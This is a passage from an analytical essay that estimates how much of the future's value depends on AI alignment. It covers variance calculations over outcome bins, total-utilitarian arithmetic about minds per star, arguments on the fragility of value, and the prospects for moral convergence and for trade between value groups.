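| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of merely human minds | 0.5 |
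| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 0.2 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 0.05 |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range, with little or no conscious experience, such as paperclips | 0 |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | −0.1 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | −1 |

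They then consider four scenarios:

- People solve every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what we would ideally want.
- People somehow never develop advanced AI or greatly enhance their own intelligence.
- A randomly chosen alien species, which has solved its own alignment problem, takes over our part of the universe.
- People build a superintelligence that isn't aligned with what we would ideally want.

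Soares expects the first scenario to go drastically better than the second, humanity without superintelligence. He thinks the second is plausibly drastically better than the third, and that the fourth is likely to be drastically worse than the other three. He rates the second low partly because he gives humanity only a 20% chance of keeping control of its part of the universe in that scenario. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens overrun it and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does.

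He also gives odds for each bin in each scenario, writing "~0" for any probability above 0% but below 0.5%. He and Bensinger warn that all the numbers are very rough and unstable and aren't based on a quantitative model. They include the numbers because even bad ones are more informative than words like "unlikely".

We can work out what a view like this implies for the variance claim by putting probabilities into the formula from the previous section. We invented these probabilities to fit the argument, and they are not Soares's. We assume a 50% chance that AI is aligned with what we would ideally want. If it is aligned, Strong Utopia has a 95% chance and Weak Utopia 5%. If it is misaligned, Unconscious Meh has a 90% chance, Conscious Meh 5%, Weak Dystopia 3%, and Pretty Good and Strong Dystopia 1% each.

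| Change to the inputs | Share of variance due to alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Alignment has a 5% chance | 81% |
| Weak Utopia is worth 0.01, Pretty Good 0.001 and Conscious Meh 0.0001 | 89% |
| Strong Dystopia is worth −10 | 36% |
| Strong Dystopia is worth −100 | 2% |

The middle bins make little difference, which helps the argument because their values are very uncertain. Soares himself guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future worse by orders of magnitude, which suggests that a universe of merely human civilisations might score far below 0.5.

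If the worst bin is a hundred times as bad as the best is good, even a 1% chance of it means that most of the variance comes from whether a misaligned AI produces something terrible or merely something empty. If the chance is 0.4%, small enough for Soares to write as "~0", alignment still accounts for only about 2% of the variance. Rounding such a chance to zero is harmless for most purposes, but not for calculating variance.

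Valuing Strong Dystopia at −100 still raises the stakes, because it doubles the gap in value between the average aligned future and the average misaligned one, from about 1 to about 2.

### Whose ideal wants?

The first scenario refers to what "we" would ideally want, and a reader of the essay asked whether she should score the futures by her own values or by some average of humanity's. Bensinger told her to use her own idea of what is good. He also predicted that a process like coherent extrapolated volition would give the same ultimate answers whether it was applied to his brain alone or to everybody's.

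Bensinger's first reason is the abundance argument above. His second is that his extrapolated self would probably prefer to take everyone else's values into account, and could do so. This second reason is about Bensinger in particular. If it were true of everyone, all people would have the same reflected values, because each person's would match the same combined result. But someone who, on reflection, wouldn't defer to other people's values would get a different answer from his, and he didn't show in his reply that such people are rare.

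The case for the peak near 1 depends heavily on this prediction. An evaluator scores futures by her own standard, while an AI aligned with humanity follows what humanity would want. She can expect aligned futures to score close to 1 only if the two agree.

If they agree only sometimes, alignment explains much less of the variance. If she keeps the values in the table of bins and the same misaligned futures, but gives aligned futures a 30% chance each of Strong Utopia, Weak Utopia and Pretty Good, and a 10% chance of Conscious Meh, alignment's share falls from 96% to 51%. If she also uses the much lower values for the middle bins, it falls to 19%. Those lower values hardly mattered when aligned futures almost always reached the top bin, but now many fall short of it.

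### Is the result built into the definitions?

Another commenter objected that comparing the first and last scenarios tells us little, because the first is good by definition and the last is bad by definition. The reply conceded much of this about the first scenario. Most people would agree that solving every problem of aiming AI at what we ideally want gives about the best possible outcome, and would disagree mainly over words such as "ideally". But the reply held that misaligned AI is not bad by definition, since an AI that fails to do exactly what we wanted might do something similar or something wildly different. Fragility and the doubts about consciousness are reasons to expect something worthless, but those reasons could be mistaken.

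That seems right, but the definitions still affect the result in a less obvious way. In the reply's example, an alien who wants as much computing hardware in the universe as possible builds an AI that wants to calculate pi. The AI fills the universe with hardware for its own reasons, and the reply counts it as aligned by accident. This definition moves any lucky success from the misaligned group to the aligned one.

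How much of the variance in value alignment accounts for can depend heavily on what "aligned" means. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and in 50 of them people successfully steer the AI towards what they want. Those 50 are worth 1. Of the other 50, 10 turn out equally good by luck and 40 are worth 0. If "aligned" means that people steered the AI successfully, alignment accounts for 67% of the variance. If it means that the AI ended up with the right aims, for whatever reason, alignment accounts for all of it, because the 10 lucky futures now count as aligned.

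Intent alignment makes an AI do what people want, which may not be what is best. Soares proposes to address this by first solving an "easy" alignment problem, aiming an AI at the single task of stopping dangerous AI from spreading. This is meant to give humanity as long as it needs to solve the "hard" problem of aiming an AI at open-ended tasks that are difficult to specify. An AI aligned in this harder sense might put up some guardrails and hand many of the choices about the future back to people.

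On this plan, intent alignment is valuable mainly for what people would do with the time. If they used it badly, the result could be poor by Soares's own standard. He and Yudkowsky write that locking civilisation into the values of twenty-first-century humans forever would be outright dystopian, and an AI that faithfully did what its makers asked could do that.

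## Why might a utilitarian see little difference between human values and paperclips?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people who could aim a superintelligence well would get close to the best attainable future. A total utilitarian has reason to doubt this, because few people would use other stars to produce the largest possible sum of wellbeing. She can partly calculate how far short of her ideal they would fall.

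### What one star could support

Suppose people align a superintelligence with ordinary human values and settle every star they can reach. Ten billion happy people live around each star, roughly the population demographers expect on Earth later this century.

Now suppose somebody uses the same star only to produce wellbeing. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a human brain uses about 20. If a simulated mind needs as much power as a brain, and half of the star's output goes to cooling and other overhead, one star could support about 10²⁵ minds. If each of them is as happy as one of the ten billion people, the star supports 10¹⁵ times as much wellbeing. Happier or more efficient minds would make the gap larger.

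If the optimised future has a value of 1, the human future has a value of 10⁻¹⁵ and a future of paperclips has a value of 0. A utilitarian who maximises expected value would therefore give up a guaranteed human future for a one in a hundred trillion chance of the optimised future, with extinction otherwise, because the gamble's expected value is 10⁻¹⁴, ten times that of the human future.

In the earlier calculation, the utilitarian gave the best outcome a 5% chance with aligned AI and a 1% chance with misaligned AI, and scored every other future 0.001. If she now scores the other aligned futures 10⁻¹⁵ and the other misaligned ones 0, alignment still accounts for about 1.4% of the variance. Almost everything she gains from alignment comes from the four-percentage-point increase in the chance of the best outcome. If she thought that outcome equally likely either way, alignment would be worth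 only about 10⁻¹⁵ to her.

### How many people would it take to change the answer?

Ten billion people per star is a strangely low figure for a civilisation with superintelligence. Forecasters expect the Earth to hold that many without terraforming, orbital habitats or any help from advanced AI. But the figure has to rise a very long way before the utilitarian's score changes much:

| What people do with each star | People per star | Score |
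|---|---|---|
| Support one Earth's worth of people | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Support a thousand Earths' worth | 10¹³ | 10⁻¹² |
| Use all its energy, each person using about as much as an average American does now (10 kilowatts) | 4 × 10²² | 0.004 |
| Run as many happy simulated people as it can power | 10²⁵ | 1 |

Most of the shortfall in the top row comes from energy that nobody uses. Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each would use about one part in four trillion of the Sun's output. If people used all of the Sun's output, the optimised future would be only about 250 times better than theirs, and the remaining gap would come from the energy needed to support human bodies and a comfortable way of life.

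If the utilitarian keeps her 5% and 1% chances of the best outcome, alignment accounts for half of her uncertainty only when an ordinary human future scores about 0.24. That takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ people per star, or 240 trillion times the original ten billion. The objection to the original figure is correct, but multiplying it by a thousand or even a billion doesn't change the conclusion. It would change if people chose to use a large part of each star's energy to run happy minds that each need very little.

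If the best future is very unlikely, ordinary futures don't need to be as valuable to matter. If the utilitarian gave the best future a one in a million chance with aligned AI, ordinary human futures would contribute more to expected value than the best one once they were worth about a millionth as much. That would take 10¹⁹ people per star, which a civilisation could support with a small fraction of a star's output.

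### Are people paperclippers to one another?

The arithmetic assumes that most people's values differ from the utilitarian's. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks how much such differences matter, starting from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile.

The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to what people care about once someone optimises for it. In the extremal version, a slightly wrong standard of value agrees fairly well with the right one about familiar options, but the agreement breaks down in the much larger space of options that a powerful optimiser searches. Knowing that an option is the best by the wrong standard then gives no information about how good it is by the right one, so its expected value is that of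 a random arrangement of matter, which is close to nothing.

This argument isn't specific to AI, so it could apply to any two people whose values differ slightly. Yudkowsky regards a future of one perfect experience repeated forever as almost worthless, but Carlsmith has friends who would be content with it. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would in effect be paperclippers from Yudkowsky's perspective. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith wonders whether even the classical utilitarians would split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure.

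He also thinks two explanations of how AI gets bad goals apply to people. Soares expects early AIs to have competing drives, with final goals that depend on how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs about the world but doesn't correct its goals in the same way. People have competing drives too, and those who resolve them differently could end up wanting very different things. Many desires also explicitly favor the person who has them, so Bob and Sally can have similar psychology without sharing a goal.

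How convincing this argument is depends on how closely people's values agree about extreme options. Suppose that two people's scores for all possible options are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. If an optimiser picks the best option it can find for the first person, the second will on average get 90% of the improvement over a typical option that she would have got from her own favourite, however many options the optimiser searches. Values would be fragile only if this agreement got much weaker for extreme options, and Carlsmith says that anyone making the argument needs to explain when and why that happens.

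He follows the argument to the point where a person trusts nobody but herself with power over the future, and then only her present self, since reading a book might change her values slightly. He thinks the assumptions lead in this direction unless something weakens them, such as evidence that people would come to agree on reflection. But he doesn't conclude that everyone else's values are worthless, and he expects a great many people to do far better than paperclips.

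Carlsmith suggests that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining a single agent with complete control. People with different values live together tolerably well partly because none of them has that much power. A reader replied that each new person has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet hardly anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people rather than eight billion. This is good evidence that strangers with different values can benefit one another, but it doesn't reassure the total utilitarian much, because a peaceful and prosperous society can still leave almost all of the available energy unused.

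### How could a wonderful future lose most of its value?

Non-utilitarians should also worry about falling far short of the best futures. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought argue that on most plausible moral views, the best futures are a small target that society is unlikely to hit unless people aim for it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with humanity's record so far. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and many of them saw nothing wrong with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is a moral catastrophe too, and that people with very different views can agree on this for different reasons. An opponent of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Someone who cares equally about people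 in all countries can point to the millions of children who die each year of easily preventable diseases. The suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals, they add, may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

Wealth and technology might solve some of these problems without any special effort, so we can't tell from the history how good a very rich future would be. To test that, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have replaced war with bargaining and restored the natural world, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

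Even here, people would have to make choices that some evaluators would consider disastrous:

| Choice | What people might do | Who might see most of the value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Have a few extremely long lives | A total utilitarian who thinks each extra year adds less |
| Population | Have vast numbers of short, happy lives | Someone who counts only the wellbeing in a life above a certain level |
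| Digital minds | Own them as property | Someone who thinks it wrong to own a being with moral status |
| Digital minds | Give them votes, though they will soon outnumber people | Someone who thinks distinctively human values matter most |
| Wellbeing | Fill space with blissful minds that have no autonomy | Someone who also values knowledge, friendship and growth |
| Wellbeing | Live varied lives of effort and achievement | Someone who values only pleasant experience |
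| Space | Settle everything within reach | Some environmentalists, and people who care most about preventing suffering |
| Space | Leave most of it untouched | Someone who prefers a planet of good lives to bare rock |

The opposite choice would also be a disaster, by some other standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people living with such a mistake might never notice it. Nobody in a contented society misses the billions more lives it could have supported, and people might even engineer themselves or their children to be satisfied with less.

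### When one bad factor spoils the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a simple model of how a single flaw could do so much damage. In this model, a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on all of them is worth 0.59. One that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the last has an average score of 0.82 but is worth only 0.1.

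In their version, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible value, only about 1.6% of futures are worth at least half that much.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society that treats digital minds well might also be more careful about population and wellbeing. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the average future is worth 0.17, and about 13% of futures get at least halfway to the best. That is a large improvement over the independent case, but most futures still fall far short. If value were the average of the factors instead of their product, the average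 future would be worth 0.5. The model therefore illustrates what fragility would mean, but it provides no evidence that the real factors multiply.

### Which views make the target small?

To compare moral views, Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future's value by comparing it with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. They call a view "fussy" if it rates only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it rates a wide range that highly.

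Linear views, such as total utilitarianism, are scope-sensitive and set no upper limit on value, so the value of a future depends heavily on its scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people could affect 20 billion galaxies, several times the figure in the book supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To achieve half of it, people would have to use at least half of the reachable resources, and use them in nearly the best way.

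Good uses of resources may also fall well short of the best ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a few ways of using energy probably produce far more value per unit than almost any others. As evidence, they cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They suspect Russell was exaggerating, and people's memories of intensity are a weak guide to what engineered minds could feel. But even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the best minds would be a thousand times as valuable per watt as ordinary ones should expect them, on average, to be at least a hundred times as valuable.

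Putting an upper limit on value might avoid all this, depending on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, humans can probably add only a tiny amount to the value that already exists, because there may be a vast number of other civilisations too far away to see. Over such a small change, even a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight, so in practice this view is linear too.

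The limit could apply only to the difference humanity makes. A single planet or star system of happy people might then achieve most of the possible value. However, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose g units of good are worth g/(g + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and g units of bad are worth -g/(g + 1). If one unit of good is a common-sense utopia, that utopia is worth 0.5.

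Whether a future with ten units of good and one of bad is better than a future with five units of good and nothing bad depends on how we apply the formula. If we apply it to good and bad separately, the first future is worth 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 and the second 0.83. If we subtract the bad first, the first future has nine net units and is worth 0.90, so it is better. On the separate method, a future can score highly without being large, but only if it contains very little suffering. Even a civilisation that fills every reachable star with flourishing life can't score above 0.5 if the bad things in it add up to one star system's worth.

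The joint method, which subtracts the bad first, gives the easygoing answer that many people would want. But it also implies that a future with a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of equally intense bad is worth 0, the same as extinction, and that adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would raise its value to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much.

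| View | Common-sense utopia | What it takes to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Almost 0 | Most reachable resources, used in nearly the best way |
| Limit on the value of the whole universe | Almost 0 | The same, in practice |
| Limit on humanity's contribution, good and bad separate | High | Good lives and almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Limit on humanity's contribution, bad subtracted from good | High | Clearly more good than bad |

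Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow range of possible views is easygoing, and that those views are rather implausible. They show that it is hard to turn common sense into a formula that gives sensible results for futures of every size, which is some reason to distrust common sense about very large futures. But a person can be confident that a common-sense utopia would be excellent, and enormously better than paperclips, without having such a formula, just as she can be confident that torture is wrong without having a complete moral theory.

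Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who is unsure which view is right and gives equal weight to a linear view that scores common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded views that score it at 0.8. The simple average is about 0.53. This average treats the difference between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, which is an arbitrary choice. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider one implication of this method absurd. When astronomers began to realise around the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought, the linear view should have become less than a billionth as influential in decisions about things of a fixed size.

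Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that treat more as being at stake on the linear view, though they don't claim to know the right method. If the linear view had a thousand times as much at stake as each of the others, the average score of common-sense utopia would drop from 0.53 to about 0.002, even though the person's moral uncertainty would be the same. Someone in her position therefore can't easily tell whether her view of alignment should resemble the utilitarian's or an ordinary person's.

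### How aligned AI could lead to a poor future

One reason to expect a future far below the best is how companies train and sell AI. They can fairly easily collect examples of good computer code, or ask people which of two poems they prefer, and customers will pay for an AI that does these tasks well. Nobody has similar data on how to make a society just or use a galaxy well, and few customers would pay for an AI that could do these things. Successful alignment may therefore mean AI that carries out whatever task its users give it, equally well for a charity or a casino.

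With AI of this kind, the future could go badly in several ways. Firms and governments that use AI to gain power will tend to end up with more of it, so people who care about other things may control a shrinking share of the future. People who love wild nature might take it to other planets, along with the hunger, disease and predation that many wild animals suffer. An advanced AI might be able to design gentler ecosystems, but somebody would have to ask for them. People might also create huge numbers of digital minds to do their work without knowing whether those minds suffer. That would be harder to judge than it is with animals, where we can look for signs of pain that we share through evolution.

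Aligning one system also doesn't make the others safe. Another developer could still deploy a dangerous AI by mistake. If developers publish a powerful model for anyone to download, somebody can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Nobody has good estimates of how likely these outcomes are, and some would be worse than others. A utilitarian would score a future that leaves the stars unused near 0, while one that spreads suffering could score below 0. Honest AI advice might prevent some of the mistakes, since a person who learned that her digital workers were suffering might want to help them. It would help less with people who understand the problem and don't care.

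### Does the scale make good worlds look worthless?

A future with billions of happy people around every star scores only 10⁻¹⁵ because the score is the ratio of its value to the far greater value that was possible. This can seem perverse, but a low ratio doesn't make those people's lives any worse. Together, their lives still contain far more happiness than all of human history.

But the gambles that come with the scale are harder to accept. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would surely take the guarantee, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such views can seem fanatical. They give one reason to distrust our intuitions, which is that people often think one particular thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and find that much more could be better. We may underestimate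 how good the best future could be in the same way. That seems plausible as psychology, but it doesn't show whether the best future is three times as good as a common-sense utopia or a billion times as good. The utilitarian gets the enormous factor from counting lives, so anyone who rejects the gamble has a reason to doubt that value adds up in that way.

Other people object to the utilitarian's optimum itself. They may value forests, galaxies and dogs, and could see a universe converted into computers for blissful minds as a nightmare. Many would say that a utopia should be somewhere people want to live. These objections explain why the utilitarian can't expect others to share her indifference between their preferred future and paperclips, though they don't show that she has scored her own ideal wrongly. If she treats every ordinary human future as a catastrophe, others have equal reason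 to treat hers as one. If each group works only for its own ideal, they may fail to prevent the extinction they all want to avoid.

The utilitarian could make her ideal much more attractive with a modest sacrifice. Simulated people could have friends, difficult projects and beautiful landscapes, and be free to end their own lives. If this took ten times as much energy per person, the utilitarian would score the result 0.1, a large loss to her but still 10¹⁴ times better than ten billion people per star. Her most promising futures may therefore be compromises of this kind, if enough people would agree to them.

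## Could reflection and trade make a human-directed future nearly as good as possible?

The total utilitarian rates an ordinary human future so low because hardly anyone in it is trying to produce what she values. People might come to share her values after thinking for longer with help from AI, or they might keep their own values and make a deal with her.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines both possibilities. They point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. Similarly, humanity could reach one of the best futures if enough people aim for it, even if very few possible futures are that good.

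### Would people come to want the same things?

Reflection would be enough by itself only if most people with power reached the right moral view and wanted to act on it. "Right" could mean objectively true. MacAskill suggests that people who doubt there are moral truths read it as the values they themselves would hold after reflection.

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence that people's values would converge, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfying preferences will both pay for hospitals. But if technology let them redesign minds, the hedonist might choose uniform bliss in which people had hardly any preferences left to satisfy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that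 are close now may end up far apart after more of it.

Moral progress is another reason for hope, since many societies have abolished slavery and given women more rights. But we judge this progress by modern values, so we should expect history to seem to have moved towards them. A total utilitarian might see an enormous loss in falling fertility, since more than a billion people would live in the United States now if its fertility rate had never dropped below four. Much past progress also came from people who protested against their own mistreatment, which is impossible for the 200 million chickens that people kill each day, people who will never exist, and digital minds designed to enjoy servitude.

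AI could correct the factual mistakes and errors of logic that cause many moral disagreements. It could also show people what they would believe after millions of years of thought, but they might not want to adopt those views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying a birthday present for her partner. She may suspect that after countless years of reflection she would no longer think her partner's interests deserved special weight, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

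They mainly argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, the truth could be so strange that people wouldn't act on it even after learning it, or would avoid learning it. Otherwise, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, as Carlsmith suspected, and they would also have to agree on which physical structures produce those experiences most efficiently.

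How much this matters depends on how much value is lost with each disagreement. Suppose there are ten independent moral questions, with an 80% chance that people settle each one as the evaluator would. If a single wrong answer loses everything, the expected value is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If each wrong answer loses only a tenth of the remaining value, it is about 0.82. The argument against convergence is therefore only as strong as the case that small moral differences greatly reduce the value of the future. As discussed in the previous section, that case is plausible for some views but unproven.

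Convergence could also weaken the case that alignment matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared human nature is specific enough to lead people to the same detailed view. They think agreement would have to come from something outside human nature, such as much better arguments for the correct view. But good arguments might also persuade AI systems and aliens. Then both human-directed futures and some futures run by misaligned AI would be better than the pessimists expect, and the gap between them might not grow much.

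### Would people spend it all on themselves?

A simpler objection to the hopeful view is that aligned AI will mainly make people richer, and people mostly spend their money on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, about 3.1% of a typical American household's spending went to charity and other voluntary gifts. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but it isn't obvious that they give away a larger fraction. Many also say they dislike the suffering of farmed animals but eat meat anyway. If people treat AI-generated wealth the same way, they will use it for their own consumption, and few will try to fill the universe with happy strangers.

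The usual reply, made by Bensinger, is that people eventually run out of selfish wants. Whether this leads to generosity depends on how they value giving. Consider someone who gets less satisfaction from each extra dollar she spends on herself but the same satisfaction from every dollar she gives away. She might spend up to $10 million a year on herself and give away the rest, so with an income of $10 billion she would give 99.9%. But if the satisfaction from giving declines at the same rate as the satisfaction from spending, she will give the same fraction at any income, so if she gives 3% now, she would still give 3% if she owned a galaxy.

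The available data fit the constant fraction better. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about people who own galaxies, because annual giving excludes fortunes that billionaires plan to leave to charity, and because even billionaires aren't rich enough to run out of things to buy.

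The utilitarian would still see a huge improvement if people spent a few percent of all resources on producing wellbeing as efficiently as possible. At 3%, she would score the future at 0.03 instead of 10⁻¹⁵. But people give to many causes, and hardly any of those causes have this aim.

Selfish preferences could occasionally serve a utilitarian just as well. Someone might want a thousand blissful copies of herself, and want two thousand twice as much. The utilitarian would be glad of the copies whatever the motive, but she would gain nothing from someone who wanted a thousand galaxies as collector's items, or unvisited shrines to himself.

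Altruists might also gain influence over time, because people who care about future generations have more reason to save, so their share of wealth could grow. But this would take a long time, and people may make the main decisions about space soon after they develop advanced AI. Also, patient egoists and fanatics would save just as much as altruists.

### What do people say they want?

Surveys give some idea of where reflection would start. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on how people compare populations of different sizes and levels of happiness. Nearly all of the 5,776 participants were recruited online in the United States.

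In one experiment, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years. Both civilisations in a pair had several Earth-like planets and no problems with overpopulation, and everyone in them was equally happy or, for half of the participants, equally unhappy. One civilisation was ten times as large as the other. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), where 4 meant no preference:

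| Populations compared | Average answer, happy lives | Average answer, unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants wanted more happy lives when there were only thousands, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. A total utilitarian would always choose the larger happy population. The participants may have worried about crowding despite the instructions, and some may have assumed that other people lived elsewhere.

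But in two other experiments, with 157 and 369 participants, people said on average that adding one happy person makes a world better, by about as much as adding one unhappy person makes it worse.

Other surveys suggest that people care about more than total wellbeing. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes unpublished research in which 69% of 198 British respondents preferred two million people living for 100 years to 64 million living for 75, even though the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total. The preference began to reverse once lives reached 150 years. According to *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 78% of 183 Americans surveyed thought human extinction would be bad, but on average they expected the future, if humanity survives, to be only about as good as the present. People who expected a better future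 tended to think extinction was worse.

Reflection seems to move people slightly towards utilitarian judgments. Caviola and colleagues asked 461 people to compare 1,000 people at the highest level of happiness with larger but less happy populations, or to make the equivalent comparison for unhappiness. They told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. One alternative was a billion people half as happy. On a scale where 4 meant that the two happy populations were equally good, the average answer was 2.91 among people told to follow their first reaction and 3.55 among those told to reflect. So even the people who reflected leaned towards the smaller population, although the larger one had 500,000 times as much total happiness. A few minutes of thought is also a poor substitute for the reflection AI might make possible.

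People also want happiness to outweigh suffering by a wide margin. In an experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants said on average that about 75% of people would have to be extremely happy, and no more than 25% extremely unhappy, for a world to be better than nothing. When the question instead described mild happiness and unhappiness as equally intense, the average fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a related finding that people would press a button to create a new world only if it had roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. That figure is an average, so a few very large answers could have raised it. Still, people's answers clearly depend a great deal on how the question is worded.

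These results make it unlikely that most people already share the utilitarian's values without realising it, but they make trade look more promising. Someone whose ideal civilisation has 1.5 million people doesn't need other galaxies and may let somebody else use them, especially if she can be sure they won't contain much suffering.

### How could a small minority get most of what it wants?

In a moral trade, people with different values each give up something they care about less to get something they care about more. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved, even though neither has changed the other's mind.

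Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a much larger trade, in which people with common-sense values make a utopia of the Milky Way and total utilitarians use all the other galaxies within reach. Suppose utilitarians hold 5% of the power. Without trade, they get 5% of the Milky Way and of the other 20 billion galaxies, and they use it as well as possible. They score the future at 0.05, because what everyone else does with the remaining 95% adds almost nothing by their standard.

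Suppose also that the majority's score depends 99% on its share of the Milky Way and 1% on its share of everything else. Without trade, the majority has 95% of both and scores the future at 0.95. Now the utilitarians offer their part of the Milky Way in exchange for all the other galaxies:

| | Majority's score | Utilitarians' score |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Complete swap | 0.99 | Almost 1 |

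Both sides gain, and the utilitarians gain about twenty times as much as their share of power would give them. In this model, the majority benefits from a complete swap whenever the weight it puts on distant galaxies is less than the utilitarians' share of power. If utilitarians held only 0.5%, the majority would lose slightly from a complete swap, so the utilitarians would have to settle for part of what they wanted.

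The majority might instead offer only a single extra galaxy for the utilitarians' part of the Milky Way, and the utilitarians would still be better off accepting. The majority would then score the future at about 0.9995, while the utilitarians would still score it at about 0.05. The choice between the two deals therefore matters very little to the majority but a great deal to the utilitarians.

Theories of bargaining differ about what would happen. Nash's bargaining solution, a standard one, selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, which here is the complete swap. But people often think that equal power entitles them to equal resources. If utilitarians had half the power, a partner who needed only one planet might still insist on half the universe, because that seems fair or because he knows how much they would give up for it.

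People could trade over time and risk as well as location. Some will want goods soon, while others won't mind waiting billions of years. Some will also be more willing than others to accept the risk that aliens already occupy a distant galaxy. Advanced AI could search for deals on everyone's behalf and perhaps make contracts impossible to break, which would remove many of the reasons people fail to trade today.

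### Half the universe is about half as good

A future can have substantial value to the utilitarian even if she doesn't get everything. If a powerful AI devoted almost half of the reachable universe to producing wellbeing, almost half to some other large-scale aim, and a few planets to people with ordinary tastes, she would score that future at about 0.5, because her values are scope-sensitive.

This works if the AI divides the resources between the two aims. If it tries to serve both aims with the same resources, the result could be poor by her standard. Having a say in the AI's decisions may not be enough either. In a parliament that decides everything by majority vote, utilitarians with 10% of the seats could get nothing. But 5% of the seats might get them more than half of what they want if the parliament allows deals and the other members are easily satisfied.

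A compromise worth 0.5 adds more expected value than the ideal if the compromise is more than twice as likely, which it may well be. The people who build an AI will probably disagree among themselves, and outsiders will press for their own values. Developers who plan to share the benefits also give their rivals less reason to race them. But the leader of a company or government might decide alone how to use its AI, or different groups might come to agree so closely that they wouldn't need to compromise.

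### What could prevent a good bargain?

Trade works well in these examples because only the utilitarians want most of the universe. If everyone else also wants as much as possible for other purposes, they may have nothing worth trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with similar values can find it especially hard to trade with each other. For example, two believers who want to devote galaxies to worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

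One use of resources can sometimes satisfy groups with different values. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create minds that have both. But if each group wants only whatever produces the most value per unit of energy, and they disagree about what that is, any mixture may be far from the best by either group's standards.

With utilitarians at 5% of the power, the result depends heavily on what the other 95% want:

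| What the others want | Utilitarians' score without trade | Highest plausible score with trade |
|---|---|---|
| All are content with the Milky Way | 0.05 | Almost 1 |
| 90% are content with the Milky Way, and 5% want everything else for another purpose | 0.05 | About 0.5 |
| All want everything for other purposes | 0.05 | About 0.05 |

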